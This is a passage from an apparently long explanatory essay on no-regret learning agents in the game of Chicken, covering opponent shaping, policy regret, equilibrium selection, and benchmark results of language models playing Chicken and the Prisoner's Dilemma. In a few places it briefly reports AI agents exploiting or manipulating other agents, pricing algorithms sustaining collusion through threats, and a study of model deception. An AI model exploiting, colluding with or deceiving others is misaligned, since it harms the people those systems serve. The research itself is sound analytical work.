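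The protection can take a long time to work. In an example from Hartline, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner gets, say, 0.01 if it plays Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. But if the leader always plays Up and the learner plays Left half the time, the leader averages 0.5 per round, while the learner's swap regret is only 0.005 per round.

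In Chicken, the highest payoff in the table is 1, and vanishing external regret implies vanishing swap regret because each robot has only two options. The extra manipulation is therefore a danger only for robots with three or more options.

How much a leader can extract also depends on what it knows. Brown and colleagues use a linear program to compute the most a leader can earn against any no-regret learner, and they construct a learner from which it can earn that much. In some games, no leader can earn this amount from a mean-based learner, because the learner would have to play dominated actions. A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs must find its best commitment by trial and error. In one family of games with M actions, the number of rounds this takes is polynomial in M against any learner with no swap regret, but exponential in M against a certain mean-based learner. That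 learner responds to totals over its whole history, which makes it easy to manipulate but also means each new experiment has to last a fixed multiple of all earlier play before the learner's reply changes.

### Choosing which agent to deploy

The two firms are the robots' principals, and each can deploy a no-regret learner or a committed robot. The table gives the firms' long-run average payoffs per morning.

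| | Other deploys a learner | Other deploys a committed robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy a learner** | about 0, about 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Deploy a committed robot** | 1, −1 | −L, −L |

This is Chicken again, with committing in place of going straight. The robots' ability to learn has only moved the conflict to the firms' choice of robot.

The table rests on several assumptions:

- The robots meet for long enough that the crashes during learning hardly matter. With the tuned step, a firm that commits alone would lose money over the first 1,000 mornings.
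- Two learners are equally likely to end up winning. If they crash at the cap of one morning in 19, they average −0.53 each instead of 0. This is still better than −1, so the game remains Chicken.
- The firms choose at the same time, and neither can replace its robot later.

In practice, the firms would probably withdraw two robots that crashed every morning. But withdrawing them limits the loss, which makes committing more attractive. In the mixed equilibrium of the deployment game, each firm commits with probability 1/L, so with a loss of L = 10, both commit in 1% of cases. If the firms would withdraw the robots soon enough to reduce the average loss to 2, each would commit half the time, and both would commit in 25% of cases.

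The distribution of crashes also depends on who plays the mixed equilibrium. If the robots play it every morning, each pair crashes on about 1% of mornings, whereas if the firms play it once, when choosing whether to commit, about 1% of pairs crash every morning. The cap that no-regret learning puts on crashes doesn't apply to those pairs, because neither robot learns. If the firms used no-regret learning to choose new robots every year, the cap would apply to the firms' choices, and both would commit in at most about one year in 19.

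A firm can also commit partially by deploying a robot that learns more slowly than its rival's, since the robot with the larger learning step tends to back down first. If both firms slow their robots down, the robots keep their no-regret guarantees but crash more often before one yields.

Brown and colleagues analyse this choice for games in general. In their metagame, both players announce a learning algorithm before a long repeated game, and each then receives the total payoff of its algorithm. A pair of algorithms is an approximate equilibrium if neither player would gain much by announcing a different one. Under a mild condition on the game, two algorithms with no swap regret can meet this test only if some correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values at once, because either player could get its own value by committing. In Chicken both values are 1, but the two payoffs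 never add up to more than 0, so two no-regret learners are never an equilibrium of the deployment game.

Brown and colleagues prove that the same instability occurs in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, because at least one player gains by replacing its learner with a committed player. Zero-sum games are an exception, because committing brings no advantage in them. They also find games in which a player whose opponent has no swap regret never lowers its payoff, and can raise it, by dropping its own swap-regret guarantee and keeping only the external-regret one.

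Whether a firm should deploy a no-regret agent in Chicken depends on its rival. The agent is the best reply to a committed rival, and its long-run average payoff cannot fall below −1, while a committed robot may average −10. But against a learning rival, the firm would average 1 by committing and only about 0 by learning. Because the agent is ready to back down, it protects its owner from constant crashes but also makes committing profitable for the rival.

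### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

A strategic agent can try to steer how the other agent learns. An agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method from 2018, calculates how the other agent will adjust its strategy next, then chooses its own adjustment partly to push the other's in a favourable direction. SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), a later method, limits this push to make learning more stable.

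*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) tests both methods in Chicken. Each agent earns 30 if both yield and −30 if they crash. If only one yields, it earns 0 and the other earns 40. The agents can predict each other's moves, but each must sometimes act without looking at the prediction. They adjust their strategies 1,000 times in each of 100 runs.

Two ordinary gradient learners, each treating the other as fixed, always end up with one going straight and the other yielding. With LOLA, the result depends on the look-ahead rate, which is the size of the adjustment that an agent expects from the other. An agent with a rate of 3 averages 33.0 against one with a rate of 1, which averages 9.8. But an agent with a rate of 10 earns nothing against one with a rate of 1. A rate of 3 is close to a principal's best choice, whatever rate the other picks. If both principals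 choose 3, however, each averages about 21, less than the 30 each would get if both agents always yielded.

In one version of the experiment, Hutter uses the original papers' simplified formulas for the two methods, which approximate the effect of the other agent's adjustment. With these formulas, both agents go straight at high look-ahead rates. An ordinary learner would start to yield here, but each agent keeps going because it predicts that the other is about to yield. Hutter describes this as arrogant behaviour. SOS shows it too, although its designers meant to prevent it.

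*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the simplified versions of LOLA and SOS crash in the game of Chicken at high look-ahead rates. The exact version of LOLA and three other methods yield under the same conditions. Chicken was the only game tested in which the exact and simplified versions of LOLA learned to behave differently.

LOLA agents may behave arrogantly because each wrongly models the other as an ordinary learner. Willi and colleagues therefore designed COLA, in which each agent correctly accounts for the other's attempts to steer it. COLA agents yield in Chicken, but they still behave arrogantly in a game where each player picks a number and does better when its own number is high and the sum is low. This shows that a correct model of the opponent is not enough to prevent arrogance.

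In that second game, Hutter finds that two SOS agents earn more than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent. The principals then face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prefers to deploy LOLA whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had both deployed SOS.

None of these methods has a no-regret guarantee. With Hutter's payoffs, two no-regret agents would crash in at most one round in seven. Agents that crash in every round each have regret of 30 per round, because always yielding would have earned 0 instead of −30.

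### What regret leaves out

When two learning robots end up with one going straight and the other yielding, the yielding robot has no regret, because regret is calculated with the other robot's moves held fixed. But if the yielding robot had gone straight every morning from the start, it would have averaged almost 1, because the other robot would have learned to yield.

Policy regret takes the other player's reactions into account. Write v(π, t) for what the agent would have earned in round t if it had followed the plan π from the start and the other player had reacted to it. Then

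Policy regret = (1/n) × [ max over π of Σ v(π, t) − Σ u(a(t), t) ].

The yielding robot's policy regret is about 2 per morning. Two no-regret agents in Chicken can never both be free of policy regret. Each would have averaged about 1 by always going straight, but their actual payoffs sum to at most 0, so their policy regrets sum to at least about 2.

A no-regret agent also fails to learn from retaliation. Suppose the other robot copies whatever the agent did the morning before. If the agent always yielded, both robots would yield from the second morning on, and the agent would earn 0. Under exponential weights, the agent and its copier instead end up each going straight on about one morning in ten, the rate at which the agent's weights stop drifting. With small steps, they crash on about 1% of mornings and the agent averages about −0.1. Its regret still vanishes, because the regret calculation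 ignores how the agent's move affects the other robot's move the next morning.

The loss can be larger in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 0.6 each if both players cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. Two no-regret agents end up defecting. Two agents that play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, earn 0.6 each in every round. By the usual measure, the tit-for-tat agents have lasting regret, because defecting would have earned more against the same moves. But they have no policy regret in the long run, because policy regret takes into account that the other player would have answered defection with defection.

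### Learning against opponents that adapt

No agent can reliably minimise policy regret, the natural alternative, against an opponent with a perfect memory. Suppose one type of opponent yields forever if the agent goes straight on the first morning, and goes straight forever otherwise. Another type does the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which type it faces can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it loses at least 2 points per morning for the rest of the game, whatever it does later.

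Earlier researchers avoided this problem with strong restrictions. A 2012 definition covered environments that react only to the agent's last few actions. In a repeated game, however, one unusual move can change the opponent's next move, which changes the agent's own, and these effects can continue long after the opponent has forgotten the original move. A 2018 version for games compared the agent only with fixed actions and assumed opponents whose strategies hardly depend on recent play.

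The measure that Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, Repeated Policy Regret, also compares the agent with plans that react to past play and change over time. They prove that average regret of this kind can vanish only under certain conditions:

- the plans in the comparison change slowly;
- those plans do not rely on a perfect memory of past play;
- the opponents do not have a perfect memory either.

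Players who remember only the last few rounds can still store information about older events in their own moves, so limiting memory is not enough. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially. If two histories agree on the last ℓ rounds, the probability of any action after one is at most 1/(1 − γ^(ℓ+1)) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.5, events more than nine rounds ago can change these probabilities by at most about 0.1%.

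The condition also limits how strongly an opponent can react to the previous round. Strict tit-for-tat fails it, since a single move by the other player changes its chance of cooperating from 0 to 1. Exponential weights fails it too, because an early round counts as much as a recent one. For two players, one of the algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8. An opponent that goes straight half the time after one history must then do so between 44% and 56% of the time after every other history. This excludes most of what people call retaliation. The algorithm also controls only a local form of the regret, which considers changing the plan in one round at a time.

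Another of their algorithms controls the full regret and allows opponents that react more strongly. It assumes that the opponents remember a fixed number of rounds, always keep some randomness in their moves, and change their strategies slowly. The number of rounds it needs to bring the average regret down to ε grows like 1/ε⁴ times the total change in the opponents' strategies and the comparison strategies. It must also track every history the players might remember, and in Chicken there are about a million possible histories of ten rounds.

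In experiments on games such as the Stag Hunt, agents that minimised the new measures reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs. Liu and colleagues also prove that if all players can run such algorithms, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game, where each player's strategy includes how it reacts to the others. In Chicken, these equilibria can be worse than any outcome that two no-regret agents would keep playing.

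### The folk theorem in Chicken

The folk theorem describes the equilibria of a game that the same two players repeat forever. If the players care about their long-run average payoffs, then for any feasible pair of averages that gives each player at least what it can guarantee by itself, some Nash equilibrium produces that pair. The players follow a sequence of moves that yields those payoffs, and if one player deviates, the other punishes it from then on.

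In Chicken, a player can guarantee itself at least −1 by always yielding, and the other player can hold it to −1 by always going straight. Any feasible pair of average payoffs is therefore possible if each is at least −1. For example, the robots can both yield every morning. Each would gain by going straight once, but the other would then go straight forever. They can also take turns going straight.

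But they can also crash on one morning in ten and yield together on the other nine, for an average of −1 each. If one robot refused to crash, its rival would always go straight, and the robot would still average −1. This crash rate of 1/L is nearly double the cap of 1/(2L − 1) for no-regret agents. Each robot has a regret of 0.9 per morning, since always yielding against the same moves by its rival would have averaged −0.1.

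A no-regret agent can upset an equilibrium that relies on threats. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies sellers whose pricing agents keep prices high by threatening to undercut any seller that lowers its price. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the lowest price wins the customer. If one seller whose profit is at or below the median switches to a no-regret strategy, the average market price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N for N sellers, or 0.33 for ten. If any five sellers switch, it falls to at most about 0.09. But if the remaining agents can tell who has switched and adapt to it, the price can stay high.

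Customers benefit when such threats fail, but in Chicken, threats can also prevent crashes. Suppose one robot yields until the other goes straight, and from then on always goes straight itself. If the second robot uses exponential weights and starts with a 50% chance of going straight, it will probably do so within a few mornings. The first robot then goes straight every morning, so the second learns to yield. The second robot has no regret, but it averages −1 in the long run, when it could have had 0 by yielding from the start.

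### When two teams train for different equilibria

A repeated game has many equilibria, so an agent that plays its part in one of them perfectly can still do very badly if the other agent is following a different one. Clifton makes this point in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, which treats the learning algorithms that principals deploy as moves in a game. His example is an asymmetric version of Chicken. If the players alternate between the two outcomes in which one of them yields, one player averages 1.75 and the other 0.5. If they play one of these outcomes twelve times for every seven of the other, their averages are equal. Either arrangement could seem fair, and a team could train its agents to follow either one. If two teams choose different arrangements, their agents may clash when they meet, even though each team's agents work well among themselves.

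Suppose both delivery firms train their robots to take turns. One firm lets the northbound robot go first, and the other lets the southbound robot go first. Neither fleet ever crashes in its own tests. When the first firm's northbound robot meets the second firm's southbound one, both go straight and crash on the first morning, both yield on the second, and keep alternating. If the firms have also taught their robots to punish any robot that breaks the rule, each robot treats the other's first move as a violation, and they crash every morning from then on.

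A no-regret agent would do better here. Against a robot that goes straight every other morning, it would learn to yield and lose 0.5 per morning on average. If the other robot punished it, it would lose 1. In the discussion of Clifton's post, one reader objected that such clashes happen only when neither agent knows whom it is facing, since even one informed agent could adapt. Another replied that an agent can know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate with it.

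Agents can also clash because they start from different beliefs. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, one agent threatens another, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener can commit to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 1 if it gives in, while if it resists, it loses 10 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff. The target then gives in only if it puts the chance of a real threat above 10%. If the threatener believes the target's estimate is 20%, it expects the target to give in, so it commits. If the target's estimate is really 5%, the target resists and the threatener carries out the threat. If both had used the same estimate and known it, the threatener would have committed only when the target was going to give in.

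## Do deployed AI systems behave like no-regret agents?

The theorems apply to a real system only if it meets their assumptions, and four of these matter most in practice. The agent must play the same game many times, learn after each round what payoffs its actions produced or would have produced, use that information to choose later actions, and keep the same payoffs throughout. Software that bids in online auctions comes closest to meeting all four. Researchers have measured the regret of some language models, with mixed results. For most other deployed systems, nobody appears to have published measurements.

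### Four assumptions and three kinds of system

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a text, called its context, and decides what to do next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a context, and these normally stay fixed during use. The agent can still learn if its context includes the history of play. The exponential weights algorithm is also a fixed program, and it learns because its output depends on running totals of past payoffs.

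But many agents start each task with an empty context. Suppose two robots run exponential weights with η = 0.1, start with a 50% and a 40% chance of going straight, and lose their memory after every 100 meetings. They crash 0.77 times on average each time they work out who yields, so they keep crashing in about 0.8% of meetings. That is almost the rate in the mixed equilibrium, whereas robots that kept their memory would practically stop crashing.

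A reinforcement-learned controller is software that learned its behaviour by trial and error, usually in simulation. Developers typically stop the learning before they deploy it. The controller can still react to what it sees, for example by braking, but it doesn't learn from a crash. In the deployment game between the two firms, it is therefore closer to a committed robot than to a learner.

Bidding software often learns during use. Hartline notes that sellers on marketplaces such as Amazon, eBay and Airbnb use algorithms, and that many marketplaces offer such algorithms to participants as products. The auctions repeat quickly, and their results are measured in money.

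It is particularly hard to assign stable payoffs to language models, because their choices depend on how the game is described. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 490 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus both cooperated in 98% of cases when the game was presented as a story, for example about two states negotiating over autonomous weapons, but practically never when they saw only a table of payoffs with actions labelled A and B. The model may care about the people in the stories, whom the table leaves out. If so, an analyst who calculates regret from the table is using payoffs that the model isn't pursuing.

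The table shows the typical case for each kind of system, though individual products differ.

| Assumption | Language-model agents | Reinforcement-learned controllers | Bidding software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rounds of the same game | Rarely, since tasks and partners vary | Often, but with changing partners | Yes |
| Feedback on payoffs | Mostly text, few numbers | Numbers in training, often none in use | Wins and prices paid, but not always what other bids would have won |
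| Updating during use | Only through the context or saved notes | Usually none until the next software release | Yes, unless the bidder follows fixed rules |
| Stable payoffs | Vary with wording and instructions | Fixed in training | Mostly, but advertisers change their budgets and targets |

### The first measurements on language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B. In each round, the model read every action's losses in all earlier rounds and then gave a probability of choosing each action. The prompt included an instruction to use this history but did not mention regret. In the basic tests, the model had two actions, whose losses were random or followed a steady or wave-like trend.

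Average regret fell over time in most cases, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard no-regret rules. Judging by their own explanations, the models tended to add up or average past payoffs and then randomise, as exponential weights does, which may explain these results. Park and colleagues also hypothesise that a model whose training data teaches it to predict the choices of people who judge payoffs imperfectly may end up imitating follow-the-perturbed-leader. This no-regret rule adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest result.

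To measure how fast regret grows, the researchers fitted the total regret after t rounds to a power of t. An exponent of 1 means the average regret per round isn't falling, and a lower exponent means it is. The table shows the exponents over 500 rounds.

| Costs | GPT-4o | Exponential weights | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, bell-shaped | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
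| Steady trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave-like trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Halving the average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds with an exponent of 0.85, compared with about six times as many with 0.60. So even if GPT-4o has vanishing regret on random costs, its average regret approaches zero too slowly for us to predict much about its behaviour from the long-run theorems.

An exponent below 1 also doesn't prove that average regret vanishes. If average regret after t rounds is 1 + 10/t, it falls every round and the fitted exponent is below 1, but it always stays above 1. Such an agent would pass both this test and Park and colleagues' second test, which checks whether average regret falls more often than it rises.

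"Do LLM Agents Have Regret?" reports two simple cases in which GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed to behave like no-regret agents. In one, the action with the lower loss alternated from round to round, but noise obscured the pattern. In the other, an adversary looked at the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. An agent that puts 90% on one action then loses 9 per round on average. The two actions' losses add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average, and the agent's regret is at least 4 per round. Only an agent that keeps its probabilities close to 50% can keep its regret low against this adversary. The strict definition of no-regret covers every possible opponent, including this one, so these models did not meet it.

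When the alternation had no noise, GPT-4 recognised the pattern and did well, although this sequence is a standard example of where picking the best action so far does badly. In another sequence, the costs alternated for a while and then one action became permanently worse. GPT-4 beat the standard rules when it read the full history, but did much worse than them when it read only a summary. In the 500-round tests, the summary gave each action's total cost, which is all the information exponential weights uses. GPT-4 was therefore not simply running exponential weights when it read the full history.

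Summaries are tempting in long games because a model that rereads the whole record every round processes a total amount of text that grows with the square of the number of rounds. Park and colleagues switched from GPT-4 to the cheaper GPT-4o for 100 and 200 rounds, and to summaries for 500. Many of the guarantees for Chicken rule out little until thousands of rounds have been played.

The models also played repeated games against each other, including six standard two-player games, 50 random games with three players and 50 with four. They did not see the payoff tables, and after each round a model learned only what each of its own actions would have earned against the others' current probabilities. In most games its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and it was often lower than that of the standard rules. If this continued for all players, their record of play would approach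 the set of coarse correlated equilibria. None of the six standard games is called Chicken, and even in Chicken, low regret would not determine how often the models crash.

### Training models to have less regret

In many real tasks an agent sees only the payoff of the action it chose, so it has to explore. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) finds that language models explore badly because they settle too early on whatever has worked best so far, repeat actions that appear often in their context, and sometimes fail to act on what they know. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more and act on what they knew more often.

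The habit of repeating frequent actions could be dangerous in Chicken. A robot that has often gone straight might keep doing so even after the other robot has stopped yielding.

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, trained models directly on regret:

1. Let the model play a task several times, writing down its reasoning in every round.
2. Calculate the regret of each run.
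3. Train the model to imitate the runs with the lowest regret, including the reasoning.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

They applied this method to three small open models and to GPT-4o mini. The table shows total regret over 50 rounds for one of the small models, Gemma-2-9b, which was trained on 25-round runs with three actions. Each cell gives the average regret over the test runs, followed by the regret in the worst run.

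| Payoffs | Standard no-regret rule | Gemma before training | Gemma after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, bell-shaped | 28.0; 50 | 20.6; 137 | 20.5; 93 |
| Random, uniform | 38.9; 55 | 28.5; 227 | 12.1; 122 |
| Wave-like trend | 12.3; 54 | 18.0; 187 | 13.3; 140 |

After training, the model's average was lower than the standard rule's in two of the three cases, but its worst run was about two to two and a half times as bad as the rule's. The worst run matters more here because a no-regret guarantee must hold on every sequence, not just on average.

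When the model saw only the payoff of its chosen action, training helped less. The regret in Gemma's worst run fell from 195 to 172, compared with 41 for a standard rule. In Qwen3-8B's worst run over 100 rounds, it fell from 228 to 187, compared with 55. In both cases, the regrets after training were not statistically distinguishable from those before it (p = 0.28). Park and colleagues could not test Gemma over 100 rounds because the history would not fit into its context of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

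These were tasks for a single agent facing a sequence of payoffs. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (July 2026) makes the link to games by studying a very small model trained to reduce swap regret. When such models play each other, their play should approach a correlated equilibrium. The paper also lists regret minimisation among the abilities that "remain unsolved for current LLMs", though this may already be out of date for the strongest systems. The detailed measurements above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published comparable ones for the leading models of late 2026.

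A model could also try to work out an equilibrium from the payoffs instead of learning from experience. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports training on randomly generated games with two or three actions per player. On unseen games with five to seven actions, the share of answers close to an equilibrium rose from 2% to 61% when the training included correct solutions, and to 37% on average when the model received only a score for how far its answer was from equilibrium. Two robots with this skill can still crash in Chicken, because each may play its part in a different equilibrium.

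### Regret in advertising auctions

Advertisers bid for space on search pages in auctions that repeat constantly. Economists traditionally infer what an ad is worth to a bidder by assuming that all bids are in equilibrium. According to Hartline, plenty of evidence contradicts this assumption for advertisers who bid often. Their bids cycle and look like the output of algorithms.

In 2015, Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos replaced the equilibrium assumption with a weaker one, that bidders have low regret. The analyst knows the bids and the auction rules but not v, the value of a win to the bidder, or r, the bidder's average regret. For every fixed bid the bidder could have made instead, the data show how many more auctions it would have won and how much more it would have paid. The regret must then satisfy

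r ≥ v × (extra share of auctions won) − (extra payment per auction).

Each alternative bid gives one such inequality, and together they determine which pairs of v and r fit the data. Suppose there are only two alternatives:

| | Auctions won | Payment per auction | Profit if v = 0.8 | Profit if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 40% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Always bid low | 20% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
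| Always bid high | 60% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

If a win is worth 0.8, the bidder's regret is 0.02 per auction. If a win is worth 1, it is 0.06. No value of v brings regret below 0.02, so Nekipelov and his co-authors would choose v = 0.8 as their estimate. But the true value might be 1, and then the bidder's regret would be three times the estimated 0.02. The method can therefore prove that a bidder has regret but not that it has none.

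Later studies tested whether the assumption of low regret predicts behaviour. Hartline reports that Noam Nisan and Gali Noti refined the method in 2017 and applied it to experiments with human bidders, where it predicted better than the classical models. In 2021, Noti and Syrgkanis used a related method on online ad auctions, and it predicted how bidders would respond to a change, such as in the number of ads for sale, better than classical methods did. These results make low regret a useful description of bidders, but the studies did not directly measure the regret of any particular bidding program.

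Other market software may behave differently. Hartline cites studies in which some natural pricing algorithms outside the no-regret families tended towards prices above the competitive level. Some had learned to respond to each other's price cuts, as in tit-for-tat, and others had made statistical mistakes. So an analyst can't assume that software has no regret just because it learns from a market.

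Auctions also provide little evidence about mutual destruction, because a bidder that bids too much usually just overpays, and the seller gains what the bidder loses.

### One-shot Chicken between language models

Cobben and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on how language models play Chicken. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 379 scenarios with the structure of Chicken. Payoffs ranged from −10 to 10, and mutual aggression was always meant to be the worst outcome for each side. Fifteen models read the scenarios without the numerical payoffs. Each model advised one side and then, in a separate query, the other, so in effect it played once against a copy of itself.

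The first two columns below come from the published results. The third is the remainder, which includes answers the researchers' software could not interpret, so it is an upper limit on the crash rate.

| Model | Both swerve | One goes straight | Crash or unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | about 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 8% | 1% |
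| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average | 77% | 13% | 10% |

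The highest figures belong to small models, except for Grok 4.1 Fast's. Unreadable answers probably account for a large part of Qwen3 30B's 37%. Across all the games in the benchmark, its score rises from 0.33 to 0.43 when only readable pairs of answers count, which suggests nearly a quarter of its pairs were unreadable.

Most of the larger models avoid crashes by both swerving, but no-regret agents would not keep doing this. Suppose two robots in the running example both yielded on 97% of mornings. By always going straight, each robot would have earned 1 more point on each of those mornings and lost at most 9 points on each of the others. Each robot's regret would therefore be at least 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.7 points per morning. A no-regret learner facing such a partner would eventually start going straight.

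Training these models to minimise regret could therefore make them less safe in Chicken, at least until one of them learned to yield. Nobody appears to have tested this. But the models' restraint already has limits, since many of them went straight in the same scenarios when they knew the other side would swerve.

The wording also affects choices in Chicken, though less consistently than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models received only a table of payoffs, the average share of choices with the highest joint payoff rose by 2 percentage points, but Grok 4.1 Fast's share rose by 38 points and Llama 3.2 3B's fell by 47. A crash rate measured on one set of stories may not hold for another description of the same game.

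Cobben and colleagues also repeated a sample of scenarios from all their games five times for 13 of the models. On average, 92% of the outcomes matched the most common one for that scenario. The models' play was therefore far from random, although their settings allowed some randomness. An opponent that can predict their moves could exploit them.

### Mixed pairs

The models in this experiment didn't know who they were playing, so Cobben and colleagues could pair one model's answers with another's without running new games. In Chicken, mixing models lowered the share of best joint outcomes by only 0.9 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Opus did 8 points worse with other models than with a copy of itself, while Qwen3 8B did 19 points better.

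The swerve rates in the table above also limit how often mixed pairs can crash. Claude 4.5 Opus swerved on both sides in 97% of scenarios, so it can crash with any partner in at most about 3% of them. No such limit applies when two aggressive models meet. When a cautious model meets an aggressive one, the cautious model mostly yields and the aggressive one wins, much as a committed robot wins against a learner. If companies notice this, they have a reason to deploy the aggressive model.

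These pairings show how separate answers combine, but not how a model would behave if it recognised its opponent or had met it before.

### Repeated play

There is much less evidence on repeated play. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares models on five games, including Chicken, which it uses to measure how willing a model is to escalate or concede as the risk of mutual loss grows. But no one appears to have published crash rates for current language models over hundreds or thousands of rounds of Chicken, either between copies of the same model or between different models.

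The closest available data come from games with more players. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of deception, had groups of identical models (GPT, Claude or Llama) play ten rounds of several games. Two of these resemble Chicken because the players do badly if they all make the same choice. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is worthwhile only if it isn't too crowded. In the Volunteer game, everyone suffers unless somebody makes a sacrifice for the group. The table shows average payoffs per player.

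| Game | Model | First round | Rounds 2–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Farol | GPT | −0.70 | −1.01 | −0.80 |
| El Farol | Claude | −1.35 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| El Farol | Llama | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Volunteer | GPT | −0.12 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| Volunteer | Claude | −5.00 | −0.71 | −1.22 |
| Volunteer | Llama | −5.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In the Volunteer game, the Claude and Llama groups averaged exactly −5.00 in the first round, which suggests that nobody in any group volunteered. Copies that draw the same random numbers run the same risk. Both models did much better from the second round on, so the copies can evidently respond to experience. Claude also improved in El Farol, while GPT's payoffs in the Volunteer game got worse. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether regret would vanish, and an average payoff does not show how often a group had the worst outcome.

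Some experiments give models no chance to learn from a conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two models choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks, so neither can use that experience in a later period. The game lasts at most ten periods, but the models don't know this. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a model does worse if it is attacked while doing nothing than if both attack.

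Researchers have also simulated people and AI systems learning together. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) includes the game of Chicken to test whether loss aversion, the human tendency to give losses extra weight, leads to worse equilibria. In another game, where both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, the loss-averse learner never did better than an opponent of a different type. Because the learners were simulated, these results are not evidence about any deployed product.

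### Incidents between deployed systems

Automated systems have blocked and harmed each other in the real world, but there appears to be no documented case in which deployed agents learned to keep doing so from repeated encounters. Fixed rules, or training that had already finished, are enough to explain the known cases.

The two robotaxi standoffs described earlier were single encounters. Training shaped how the robotaxis drove, but the reports contain no evidence that the cars adjusted to each other during the standoffs.

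A case from 2024 did involve repetition. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. In a San Francisco parking lot full of Waymos, the cars honked at each other night after night and woke the neighbours. The cars did not learn to stop; Waymo's engineers changed the software after people complained.

Pricing programs have produced a similar loop. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until they passed $23 million. A program that learned from its sales would have detected that nobody buys a textbook at that price.

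The most damaging example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, US market regulators traced it to an investor's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms then began to buy and resell the contracts among themselves, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster. The selling program followed a fixed rule, and the regulators' explanation holds whether or not any of the other firms' programs were learning.

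Incident reports can't show whether a system has low regret, because they leave out the encounters that went well. In Chicken, a count of crashes is of little use without a count of the times one player drove straight and the other swerved. To check driverless cars for regret, an investigator would need a record of every time two of them met at a narrow gap and which one went first. The cars' operators may have such records, but they don't appear to have published them.

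## What would make crashes between learning agents rarer?

A fair traffic light at the gap, which shows green to one robot chosen at random each morning, prevents all crashes if both robots obey it, and obeying it is a correlated equilibrium.

Robots without a common signal might not reach this arrangement, because they draw their moves independently. When they learn with exponential weights, one robot usually ends up yielding every morning, and its owner loses 1 point each time.

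Somebody has to install the light, and both firms' robots have to respond to it. Without a penalty, a firm gains if its robot always goes straight, because the other robot learns to yield on both colours and the firm averages 1 point instead of 0. A fine of more than 2 points for running a red light removes this 1-point gain, because the firm's robot sees red on only half the mornings.

### Learning to take turns

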